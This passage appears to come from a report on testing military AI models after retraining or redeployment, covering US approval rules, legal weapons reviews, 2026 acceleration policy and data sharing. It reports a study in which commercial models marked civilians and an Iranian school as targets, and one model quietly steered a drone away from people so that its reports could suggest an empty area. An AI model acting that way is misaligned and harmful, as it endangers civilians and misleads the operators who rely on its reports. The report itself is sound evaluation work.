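The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. A move from desert to jungle could therefore require new approval even if the software had not changed. The policy section sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so a fall in accuracy from 93% to 85% does not automatically trigger a review.

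Many military models do not go through that review. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The directive's testing rules still cover these weapons, but not unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. The California aircraft detector would not count as a weapon if analysts used it only to search satellite images, although a mistake in their report could later lead to an attack.

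Instruction 5000.61 fills part of this gap, because the Department of Defense reads it as covering learned models and their training data whether or not a weapon is involved. Under this reading, official acceptance of a model for desert surveillance would not automatically extend to the Arctic. But the instruction leaves the details to the armed services and agencies, and none had published procedures for learned models when the guidebook appeared in February 2025. In 2026 the web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the department's developmental test office, still referred testers to the guidebook because the office had no formally approved policy of its own.

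The guidebook gives more specific advice on retraining than the binding rules do. After a deliberate change, developers may need to update the test data and performance measures and, depending on the change, validate the data and the model again. Programmes should also plan for new certification under the directive. This means keeping the test team and its equipment after a system enters service, which a conventional programme might not do.

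The CDAO framework addresses the difference between test conditions and the field. It advises testers to see the training data early, include realistic conditions from the start, and give priority to extreme cases and conditions with few training examples. It also recommends releasing a system in stages, for example to selected users first. These recommendations don't specify how many labels a test needs, so a programme could follow them all and still run a test too small to detect a 10-point loss.

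### Legal reviews and allied rules

A legal weapons review determines whether using a weapon would break the law of war. Under the US directive, the department's General Counsel helps review the legality of weapons that officials submit for senior approval, so lawyers examine a modified autonomous weapon again if it needs new approval. The directive does not separately require a new legal review each time developers retrain a model within the scope of an earlier approval.

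Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds Britain and most other NATO members, but not the United States, which has not ratified it. Because the duty covers acquisition, an ally bound by the protocol must review any new weapon it receives and cannot simply rely on the supplier's approval.

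The article does not define when a changed weapon becomes a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross's advisory guide to these reviews includes weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. Even under that guidance, correcting a display fault hardly requires a new review. The case for one is much stronger when retraining or a new theatre changes what the model can tell apart. If lawyers approved a weapon on evidence that it rarely mistook civilian lorries for military ones, and the lorries in the next theatre look different, that evidence no longer supports their approval.

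### The position in late 2026

US policy in 2026 has favoured faster fielding. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes an *AI Acceleration Strategy* from January that requires the department to adopt the most advanced general-purpose models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the deadline. It listed assurance, meaning evidence that the technology is reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars, but assigned no office or money to it.

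The board cannot waive tests that Congress has required, but Directive 3000.09 is department policy and may be easier to change. The June memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report published by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. Counted from 5 June, that period ended in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 directive should check for a newer edition.

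More systems may also come within the directive's definition of autonomy. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The requirement for senior approval depends on that term, so the disagreement affects which moved or retrained models are reviewed.

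On 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, some of which use learned models to recognise targets. If another service or agency has already cleared a component, configuration or test result, approvers must use the existing evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The department's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, rules out a second safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. It generally allows ten days for legal review once the lawyers have the information they need.

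Retesting an unchanged explosive charge would add little, but a recogniser that worked at a desert base may mistake gulls for drones at a harbour, even though the system, its configuration and its purpose are the same. It therefore matters whether approvers treat a new environment as a material change. The memo's exact wording matters too, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected version in November.

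The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the defence secretary and not to the service buying a weapon, approves operational test plans for major programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office cut from 94 staff to 46, saying some of its work was redundant and not required by law. The directive still makes the office responsible for test standards, including those for changes to a weapon after its initial operational tests.

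Project Agincourt, which Hegseth began on 30 September 2026, is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 2 December the project's leaders had issued a memo with near-term deadlines for the command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would give a similar command its own operational test authority, but the provision still needed agreement from the House when the National Law Review described it.

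### The dispute over speed and independent testing

Supporters of faster updates argue that delay also leads to deaths. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force as saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The September memo accordingly tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system. Keeping an old model because it passed an old test can be more dangerous than updating it. Maven's detectors, for example, performed poorly in Ukraine until suppliers retrained them.

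Lockheed Martin presented a version of the faster approach in February 2026. Defense News reported that in a trial called Project Overwatch, at a base in Nevada, an F-35 fighter carried a model that analysed data about the aircraft's surroundings and suggested potential targets to the pilot. Jake Wertz, a company vice president, said it was equally important to be able to "re-program the AI model on the ground" in time for the next sortie. This could mean retraining the model or loading a different version. The report is evidence that an update can reach the aircraft quickly, but it gives no accuracy figures to show whether the updated model works better.

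Testers can still run a useful test when a model is updated between sorties. If they have already labelled 2,500 recordings, they can run the new version on all of them before the aircraft takes off and see whether its accuracy on familiar targets has fallen by more than a percentage point or two. New targets are harder to test because there are few recordings of them, and faster computers don't change that. If aircraft have met a new type of radar only five times and the updated model recognises all five signals, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that radar is at least 55%.

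Frequent updates also make a test set less reliable. Suppose developers submit 20 versions, each slightly below the requirement and with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers who can see the recordings may also adjust the model until it does well on those in particular. The Department of Defense recommends setting aside separate data for outside testers, but this would prevent the problem only if the testers kept the data from the developers and refreshed them regularly.

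Critics mainly object that the department is adopting AI faster than it can test it. Kane and Chaudhry accept that many old barriers should have been removed sooner, but they object that the department increased the number of advanced-AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without adding matching test facilities, staff or legal support. They also argue that rushing an evaluation can be self-defeating, because troops who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. They report that US Central Command used AI to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. At that rate, an undetected fall in precision from 95% to 90% would add 50 wrong targets a day for people to catch.

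Independent testing has lost capacity but has not been dismantled so far. The director's office still exists and the rules still require operational tests, but the office has half its former staff, while retraining increases the number of model versions to examine. A command that tests its own systems would know the mission well and could arrange realistic trials quickly. It would also have a reason to approve what it wanted to use, so another organisation would need access to the raw results and the power to delay a release.

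The department's newer software policy might reduce the conflict. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that an instruction of September 2026 connects operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and deliver software. Independent testers could place their own hidden test set in those systems and run every new version on it without adding days to the schedule. One part of the directive's approval process also supports quick updates, because developers of an autonomous weapon must show before fielding that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must still collect and label examples for a new theatre or a new enemy weapon. A force that has only five labelled examples can release the model to a few closely supervised users while it gathers more.

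## General-purpose models whose training data are unknown

An armed force that buys a commercial language model usually cannot identify the model's source domain, because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build these models for general use, seldom let customers see the training data. A large language model learns to continue text by training on a large collection of writing. A vision-language model also learns from images, so a user can give it a satellite photograph and ask in plain English which buildings are military. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argued that worry about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from the use of such models in military intelligence and targeting. The market has grown since the leading companies dropped their bans on military use. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that dropping the bans also allowed smaller states to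 license the models.

### Measures that need the training data

Without the source data, a buyer cannot calculate a transfer distance or set-difference coverage. The buyer cannot use the error bound either, because the source error and the distance are both unknown. Many label-free estimates need class probabilities, internal features or a second training run, but a supplier that sells access over a network may return only the model's final answer. A buyer can prompt the model for a confidence figure, but that figure is also model output and needs its own calibration test. The Pentagon advises that testers see training data early, which they can do only if the contract gives them access.

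A buyer can use its own labelled test set as the reference in place of the training data. For example, a unit that has tested a model on 1,000 labelled desert images can measure how far Arctic images lie from those, list the conditions that are new, and run shift alarms against the desert set. A large distance means the unit has no evidence of how the model performs on such images. The model may still do well on them, since the supplier may have trained it on millions of pictures of snow.

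### Test items in the training data

Suppliers gather much of their training data from the web, which also holds many public tests. If a model was trained on 300 of a test's 1,000 questions, along with their answers, it might get all 300 right but only 70% of the rest. Its score would then be 79%, nine points above its accuracy on new questions. A buyer cannot confirm that a supplier kept test questions out of the training data.

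Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes two checks for whether models had memorised the test data. In one test, models had to work out where people lived from a week of their posts, which came from a data set that had been public since 2010. The researchers also gave each model only the pseudonyms of 185 users. A model that had memorised the data set could have located these users, but none did better than guessing New York for everyone. A model might still recall a location from the wording of a post, so this check rules out only recall from pseudonyms. In the other test, models had to locate photographs. The researchers repeated it with photographs taken after the models' knowledge cutoff, and the results were similar. This check is stronger because the models could not have memorised the newer photographs.

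### Prompts, tools and people

A unit that adopts a language model also adopts a prompt (the written instructions), the tools the model can call, and the software that selects its inputs and displays its answers. Changing any of these can change the results. *VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific images, lets every model run code and use image-inspection tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but the Claude model called tools 3.6 times as often. If a military network blocked those tools, the two scores might no longer be close, and the benchmark does not show which would fall further.

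Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that testers should evaluate the model together with its data, interfaces, operators, command structure and pace of work. A model that performs acceptably on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently when staff have to process thousands of outputs under pressure. Such tests are expensive, though, and a unit that found a failure would still have to test the parts separately to find the cause.

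### The Vals AI study

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tests whether commercial models will help choose targets. Vals AI is an independent evaluator in San Francisco whose customers include parts of the US government. Its researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

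They used three settings. In the first, they built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics, and asked the models to mark military targets in drone images of it. In the second, the models reported whether people were visible in a long series of drone images, and each positive report was followed by an image of the same place after a simulated strike. The third used real satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military compound. A US strike hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The images dated from 2024 and 2025, by which time a wall had separated the school from the compound for years.

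The table gives results for six of the models under plain requests. The figures come from NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* and the Albanian news site Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*.

| Model | Drone responses that marked at least one target | Minab responses that marked the school |
|---|---|---|
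| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 0% |

The drone figures measure models' willingness to do the task. They are not error rates, because a response with a box around a tank counts the same as one with a box around a child. Vals AI writes that models "often" marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers, but it did not set out to measure targeting accuracy. In one scene Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians, and several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. Calculating an error rate would also require counting the civilians whom the models correctly left unmarked.

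The Minab figures are closer to an error rate, because a mark on the school is always a mistake. Each model answered 32 times. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the researchers counted a response if a box covered the building or a marked point fell within its outline. Under that rule, one large box around both the compound and the school might count too. For Opus 5.5, which marked the school 22 times, the sampling error is about 16 percentage points either way. A model that never marked it in 32 attempts could still have a true rate of up to 9%. These margins cover only the randomness of answers about one place, not how often a model would mark a school in another town.

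The zeros for OpenAI's models may mean that the models recognised a civilian building, or that they declined to mark anything. Declining probably explains at least part of the result, because GPT-6 Astra rarely marked targets in the drone images either. When the researchers described the same task differently, OpenAI's three models marked the school in 28% to 41% of trials. A buyer who saw only the first result could mistake a refusal to mark targets for an ability to recognise civilian buildings.

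According to Albeu, GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in the seventh round of the series of drone images, GPT-6.1 Sol in the ninth and Opus 5.5 in the 18th, while five other models completed the task. A model's answer can therefore depend on what it has already seen, which a test with single images would not show. In a version where models also steered the drone, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon sent it only to places without people after the first few rounds. An officer who read only the reports might conclude that the whole area was empty of people.

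Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said the examples clearly broke its rules. In a Bloomberg report, republished by NDTV as *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a company spokesperson added that the study assesses Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation. The spokesperson also said today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models, suspends accounts that break its rules, and is developing more safeguards against misuse involving drones. Anthropic had also begun work on new safeguards.

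Anthropic's point limits what can be concluded from the study. The study left out legal checks, human oversight and current targeting procedures, and the researchers had no access to the versions that suppliers adapt for government. But anyone who used Claude to search satellite images would be relying on this same image recognition, and the people checking its output would have to catch every case where it marked the school wrongly.

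### When the supplier changes the model

Vals AI also ran older models on the satellite images. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of responses, and Opus 5.5 in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. The researchers link Claude's increase to a January 2026 revision of its "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The timing is consistent with this, but the cause remains uncertain because Anthropic presumably changed much else between the two versions. For a buyer, the size of the change matters more than its cause, because a unit that had approved one version for a task would have received a very different tool under nearly the same name.

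A supplier can also change its terms or lose its customer. On 8 October Anthropic announced rules that bar the use of Claude to build targeting software. The company had already fallen out with the Pentagon over terms of use, and its models are now gone from defence platforms except for some intelligence work, according to a BBC report that Bloomberg cites. OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreements for classified use. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the Pentagon weakens each company's power to enforce its own rules by using several suppliers. Using several suppliers also gives testers more models to examine, and the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models leaves little time to test each one.

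### Language models in Maven

What is publicly known about language models in Maven comes largely from unnamed sources, and it concerns a different task from the one Vals AI tested. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes African Lion, a multinational exercise in Morocco in spring 2026. Military and industry sources told the reporters that Maven's user interface relied on Claude, which let operators search and summarise battlefield data in plain English. The Decoder describes a larger role, reporting that Claude, built into the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

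The two accounts are compatible, since a tool can answer a plain-English question with a list of targets. But searching records can go wrong in different ways from searching photographs. A record-search tool may overlook a relevant document or report an old entry as current. Neither account gives a rate for such errors.

The public evidence also does not establish that a language model chose the school in Minab. Futurism, relaying the *New York Times*, reports a preliminary finding that officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, says investigators later identified two main failures: staff had missed a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site, and the military's systems did not exchange data. Bloomberg reported in September that overreliance on AI had also played a part, and Palantir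 replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Opus 5.5, the version that marked the school most often in the study, cannot have contributed to the strike because Anthropic released it only that month.

### What a buyer can still test

A private test set built from mission data works even if nobody knows what the model was trained on, because it directly measures accuracy in the target domain. The buyer should use recent, unpublished material. Minab, for example, is a poor test for future models because they may learn from news coverage that the building is a school. Test images sent to a supplier's servers could also end up in the supplier's next training set, so the buyer should run the test on its own computers or sign a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping the images.

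The test should match the model's job. For a tool like the one in Maven, testers could take thousands of records, add a note like the one that staff missed, and count how often the model's summary mentions it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that systems built on frontier models could underestimate civilian harm or recommend actions that escalate a conflict, so a test of a planning tool should check for those errors too. Testers also have to count refusals, because a model that refuses 30% of requests and answers 95% of the others correctly gives a correct answer to only about two-thirds of all requests.

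Paired tests show what a model's answer depends on. Testers can change a single feature of an image, such as the red cross on a vehicle's roof, and see whether the answer changes as it should. Editing can leave traces that affect the model, so they should also edit the other image in the pair in a way that should not change the answer. They can also keep the image and reword the request. Conflicting answers reveal errors without labels, as they do with retrained copies of a model.

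Some of those conflicts will be due to chance. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that language models are inherently probabilistic, so the same question can get different answers. A model that is right on a question 70% of the time has a 97% chance of being right at least once in three runs, but only a 34% chance of being right in all three. The best-scoring model on VIALS-AA answered 103 of 161 tasks correctly in all three runs. Artificial Analysis found that models about equally likely to be right at least once differed in how consistently they were right. A buyer should therefore ask whether a supplier's figure is for a single run, at least one correct run in several, or every run.

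Repeated runs on the same images need no new labels, but they soon add little precision. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and half the variance in its results comes from differences between images and half from chance differences between runs. With 100 labelled images, the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points for one run, 6.4 for three and 5.6 for thirty. One run on 300 labelled images would reduce it to 4.5.

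Retesting at every version is easier if the contract fixes the version and requires the supplier to keep the old one available for comparison. Running a small set of test images every day can also reveal changes the supplier has not announced. Twenty images would have been enough to notice the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, since about one of the 20 responses would have contained a target before the change and about 18 after it. But detecting a fall in accuracy of a few percentage points takes hundreds of labelled images or more.

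Published defence benchmarks can add to a private test set but not replace it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) has language models act as military decision-makers in multi-turn simulated conflicts. Drinkall tested three models in 90 simulations, using four measures that include a Civilian Target Rate and a Dual-use Target Rate. The measures come from the law of war and military doctrine, so they concern what a model chooses to attack and not merely whether it answers. But suppliers have replaced many of their models since October 2025, and choices in a written simulation are weak evidence of how well a model would interpret a photograph.

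### Different kinds of AI, and the case for breadth

Writers on military AI often cite results from very different systems side by side. A Military Times article, for example, discusses the Minab strike together with Maven's detection figures and the overconfident missile recogniser from 2021. Defenders of the technology object that a fault in one kind of AI is not evidence against another kind. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, notes that about 40 militaries have fielded weapons with substantial autonomy since the early 1980s. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, makes a similar distinction. She told Democracy Now! that armed forces have used AI since the 1960s, but that using large language models in targeting decisions is new.

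The objection holds for measured error rates. Maven's trouble with snow does not predict how well Claude will summarise reports. A language model's marks on a school are not evidence against a ship's automatic gun, and 40 years of experience with automatic guns does not show that a language model is reliable. But the objection does not apply to the proofs about unlabelled data, which hold for any program that assigns answers to inputs. For example, a decoy that looks identical to the real target can defeat both a small detector and a large general model.

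Supporters of general models can also argue that broad training leaves fewer conditions unfamiliar. The detectors built on foundation models lost the least accuracy between climate zones. In a newer test, Anthropic researchers asked models to locate 6,000 social-media photographs from different continents without tools or search. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km. In an earlier study, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game of locating street scenes, had a median error of 151 km, although they saw different images and could look around. Few specialised models would work on such a wide range of places.

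But the web is full of people's photographs, so the test may lie well inside the model's source domain. The web has far fewer images from military thermal cameras and radars. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 position paper, lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI in weapons. Another of Anthropic's tests shows how much performance can drop when conditions change. Models wrote guidance software for a simulated drone that had to reach a vehicle. The software from Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80% of launches against a parked car in a bright colour, 47% when the car moved, and 8% in a setting with a low-contrast vehicle. This test measures programming more than recognition, but the model's wide knowledge did not make its software robust.

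According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, general-purpose models would probably need training as extensive as that of Waymo's driverless cars before they could power autonomous weapons. Those cars work only in limited, carefully mapped places, after millions of miles of data collection. For less dangerous work, such as sorting reports or suggesting images for an analyst to examine, a general model's breadth is a good reason to try it. A buyer can test it and a specialised model on the same private test set and choose by the results, without seeing either model's training data.

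## How learned information is shared, and what is gained

A unit that lacks labelled images of a new theatre can sometimes use what another unit, service or ally has learned there. The other party might send its images, a trained model or only the model's outputs. These options differ in what the receiver can do with them, what the sender reveals and how much data must cross the network.

### The forms of sharing

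The sizes in the table assume 10,000 images of 1 megabyte (MB) each and a detector with 24.4 million parameters, stored at four bytes per parameter. OGC's transfer-learning report describes a model with that many parameters for mapping French land cover.

| Shared item | What the receiver gets | What the giver reveals | Amount to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Images or signals for any use, including new labels | Places, times, sensor quality and everything else in view | 10,000 MB |
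| Labelled set | Data ready for training and testing | The same, plus what the giver looks for and how it sorts it | Slightly more than the raw data |
| Trained weights | A working model that it can fine-tune | What the model can and cannot recognise | 98 MB |
| Add-on weights | A specialised version of a model it already has | The conditions the giver has prepared for | Often under 1 MB |
| Predictions | Answers about particular inputs | What the giver has observed, and where | About 100 bytes per detection |
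| Model updates | A share in a jointly trained model | Changes that the giver's data made to the weights | 98 MB each way in every round |

Sending the images over a 1-megabit-per-second radio link would take about 22 hours, compared with 13 minutes for the weights and less than a millisecond for one detection.

Sharing raw data gives the receiver the most freedom. If an ally has given intact and destroyed tanks the same label, the receiver can relabel the images to separate them, which it cannot do with only the model's weights. The weights also suit only the kind of input the model was built for, such as images with three colour bands.

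Add-on weights adjust a model without replacing it. In low-rank adaptation, a common technique for large models, developers leave a matrix of weights W fixed and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows contain about 65,500 together, or 0.4% as many. A navy could send its ships one small file for the Arctic and another for the tropics, but only ships with the same version of the base model could use them.

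Predictions can also serve as training data. The receiver runs the giver's model on its own unlabelled images, or asks the giver to do so, and trains a new model on the predictions. The two models can have different designs. However, the new model will tend to reproduce the old one's mistakes.

### Federated averaging

Federated learning trains one model across several data holders, who exchange model updates but not their data. The usual method is federated averaging.

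1. A coordinator sends every participant the same starting weights.
2. Each participant trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. Each sends back its new weights and the number of examples it used.
4. The coordinator averages the weights in proportion to those numbers and sends out the result.
5. The participants repeat the process until accuracy stops improving.

If participant k has n_k examples and ends its training with weights w_k, and n is the total number of examples, the new shared weights are

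w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Suppose three services train a vehicle detector together, and one of its millions of weights starts at 0.40.

| Service | Images | Share of images | Weight after local training | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Navy | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Air force | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The new shared weight is 0.56, and all three services start the next round with this weight. A plain average would have been 0.50, because it would count one air force image as much as six army images.

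The proportions come from the aim of imitating a single model trained on all 10,000 images. Let F_k be the model's average loss on service k's images, where loss is the measure of error that training reduces. The average loss on all the images is then F = Σ (n_k / n) F_k. A training step moves the weights a small distance η against the slope of the loss, and the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes, so

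w − η∇F(w) = Σ (n_k / n) (w − η∇F_k(w))

If each service takes one step using all its images, the average equals the result of one step on the pooled images. Services usually take many steps between exchanges to reduce transmissions, so the average only approximates the result of training on the pooled images. The approximation gets worse as the services' data differ more, which is one way sharing can lower accuracy.

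Federated learning does not always reduce the amount of data sent. With the 98 MB detector, 100 rounds would require each service to send 9,800 MB and receive about as much. The air force's 1,000 images total 1,000 MB, so it would send nearly ten times as much data as it would by sharing the images themselves. The benefit is that it does not have to share its images, though the model updates can still leak some of what is in them. The services also have to agree on the labels, the input format and the model's design before the first round.

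In *War Machine Learning*, his doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku, former naval officer Vasankari (2026) finds that armed forces depend on commercial generative models that do not match military needs. He proposes federated learning as a secure way to build military foundation models together. The transmission problem is much worse for foundation models because of their size. One with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would require 140 gigabytes each way in every round, or 13 days over the same radio link. National data centres with fast connections could manage this, but ships and brigades would have to exchange something smaller, such as add-on weights.

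### The Army's recogniser on small drones

The US Army's aided target recognition software finds possible targets in sensor data and shows them to soldiers. The Army developed it mainly for ground platforms and is extending it to small drones, according to the Army's own article, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025). The C5ISR Center, an Army laboratory for sensors and communications, has worked on small drones with the research agency DARPA since 2019. During an exercise at Fort Irwin in California, a drone took off, searched an area and reported the targets it detected without further human action. The detections appeared on devices that soldiers already carry, so the Army did not have to field new hardware. One squad leader called the system a game changer. As of August 2025, the Army had not yet fielded the system.

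In October 2026 ExecutiveGov reported that the center had tested the software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' feedback to adapt it to new drone missions. The Army trains the models on images of targets from a range of environments so that the models can find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions. The center is also working with companies to put the software on commercial drones. A live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona was planned but had not yet taken place.

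These accounts document that the Army moved the software and soldiers tried it, but they give no accuracy figures from before or after the move. A drone's camera changes the viewing angle and the size of every target in pixels, so scores from ground vehicles are poor evidence of how well the drone version works. Fort Irwin and Yuma are both in desert, so even a good result at Yuma would leave forest and snow untested. It is also unclear whether the drone version reuses the earlier weights, the earlier training images or mainly the engineers' experience. Measuring what the reuse gained would require comparing the drone version with a model trained from scratch on drone images.

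### Common platforms

A common platform lets users share predictions. With Palantir's Maven Smart System, for example, staff in different headquarters can work from the same detections and records. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations. The purchase shows that allies can use the same software, but not that they share detectors or training images. Two nations could use the same interface with models trained on different theatres, in which case detections that look identical on the map would deserve different amounts of trust.

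In September 2025 Britain signed its own partnership with Palantir. According to the UK government's announcement, *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, the company and the British armed forces will develop AI tools for planning and targeting that have "already" been tested in Ukraine. The announcement is a statement of intent. Tests in Ukraine would also mainly show how well the tools work there, so British forces would need results from the places where they expect to operate.

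### Ukrainian battlefield data

The most substantial public arrangement for sharing training data is Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian platform on which companies train models for drones. In a way it is the reverse of federated learning, because the data stay in one place and companies bring their models to the data. The government created the legal basis in March 2026 with a resolution that lets domestic and foreign partners train models without direct access to sensitive databases, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*.

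The data set contains 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, drones and other subjects, mostly from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. Applicants must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no businesses there and no sanctions against them, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026). By late September, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on the platform and three resulting products were in combat use, LB.ua reported in *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026), citing the ministry.

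Ukraine also runs Brave1 Dataroom, a separate platform built on Palantir software. According to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, it began with visual and thermal images of aerial targets, such as Shahed attack drones, which companies can use to train, test and validate models. More than 100 Ukrainian companies were using the platform by the time of a later ministry announcement, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

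Britain is the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs. Its prime minister signed an AI agreement with Ukraine on 24 August 2026, and a month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but not access to the platform itself, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay to protect troops still fighting. Because of the delay, the data will not include the newest Russian equipment and camouflage for a time.

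Ukraine charges companies no fee for the data, but they must license any software they develop with it to the Ukrainian army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* (2026), citing a November *New York Times* report. Ukraine gives up some secrecy and may gain better software than its own companies would have built.

The British side of the arrangement was still mostly a plan in autumn 2026. The companies could start only after a selection process and Ukrainian export-control checks. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that a defence source said in August that Britain was "considering" the data for decision support and target identification. The UK government's press release, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026), describes pilot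 projects with three British start-ups as "rolled out", but according to the same release, one project, which uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors, was only about to start at a British defence site. Another would explore developing low-power chips for drones.

Using the cable project in Britain would move it to a new domain, so it will need testing. It is meant to protect bases there from protesters and people gathering intelligence, who may behave quite differently from soldiers near a front line. British soil and traffic may also change the signals.

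Two accuracy claims accompany these announcements. The Ukrainian ministry states that a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Calculating that percentage requires a count of the targets the system missed, and the ministry does not explain how it counted them. If it counted only targets that people had also found, the true figure is probably lower. The head of a company that used the platform claims a rate of false signals below 5% during training. If this means that the model flags 5% of harmless objects, and 1% of objects are targets, a detector that finds 70% of targets would be wrong in about seven alarms out of eight. If it means that 5% of alarms are false, its alarms are reliable. The claim could mean either, and results from training are weak evidence of how a model will perform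 in new conditions.

### Fewer labels and faster fielding

Reusing a model should reduce the number of labels needed because much of what it has learned, such as how to find edges and shapes, also applies to new objects. Developers can freeze most of the network's layers and train only the rest, which takes fewer examples because there are far fewer parameters to adjust. In one of OGC's experiments, the company Pixalytics froze all but one layer of a network and trained that layer to detect a type of waste plastic in satellite data.

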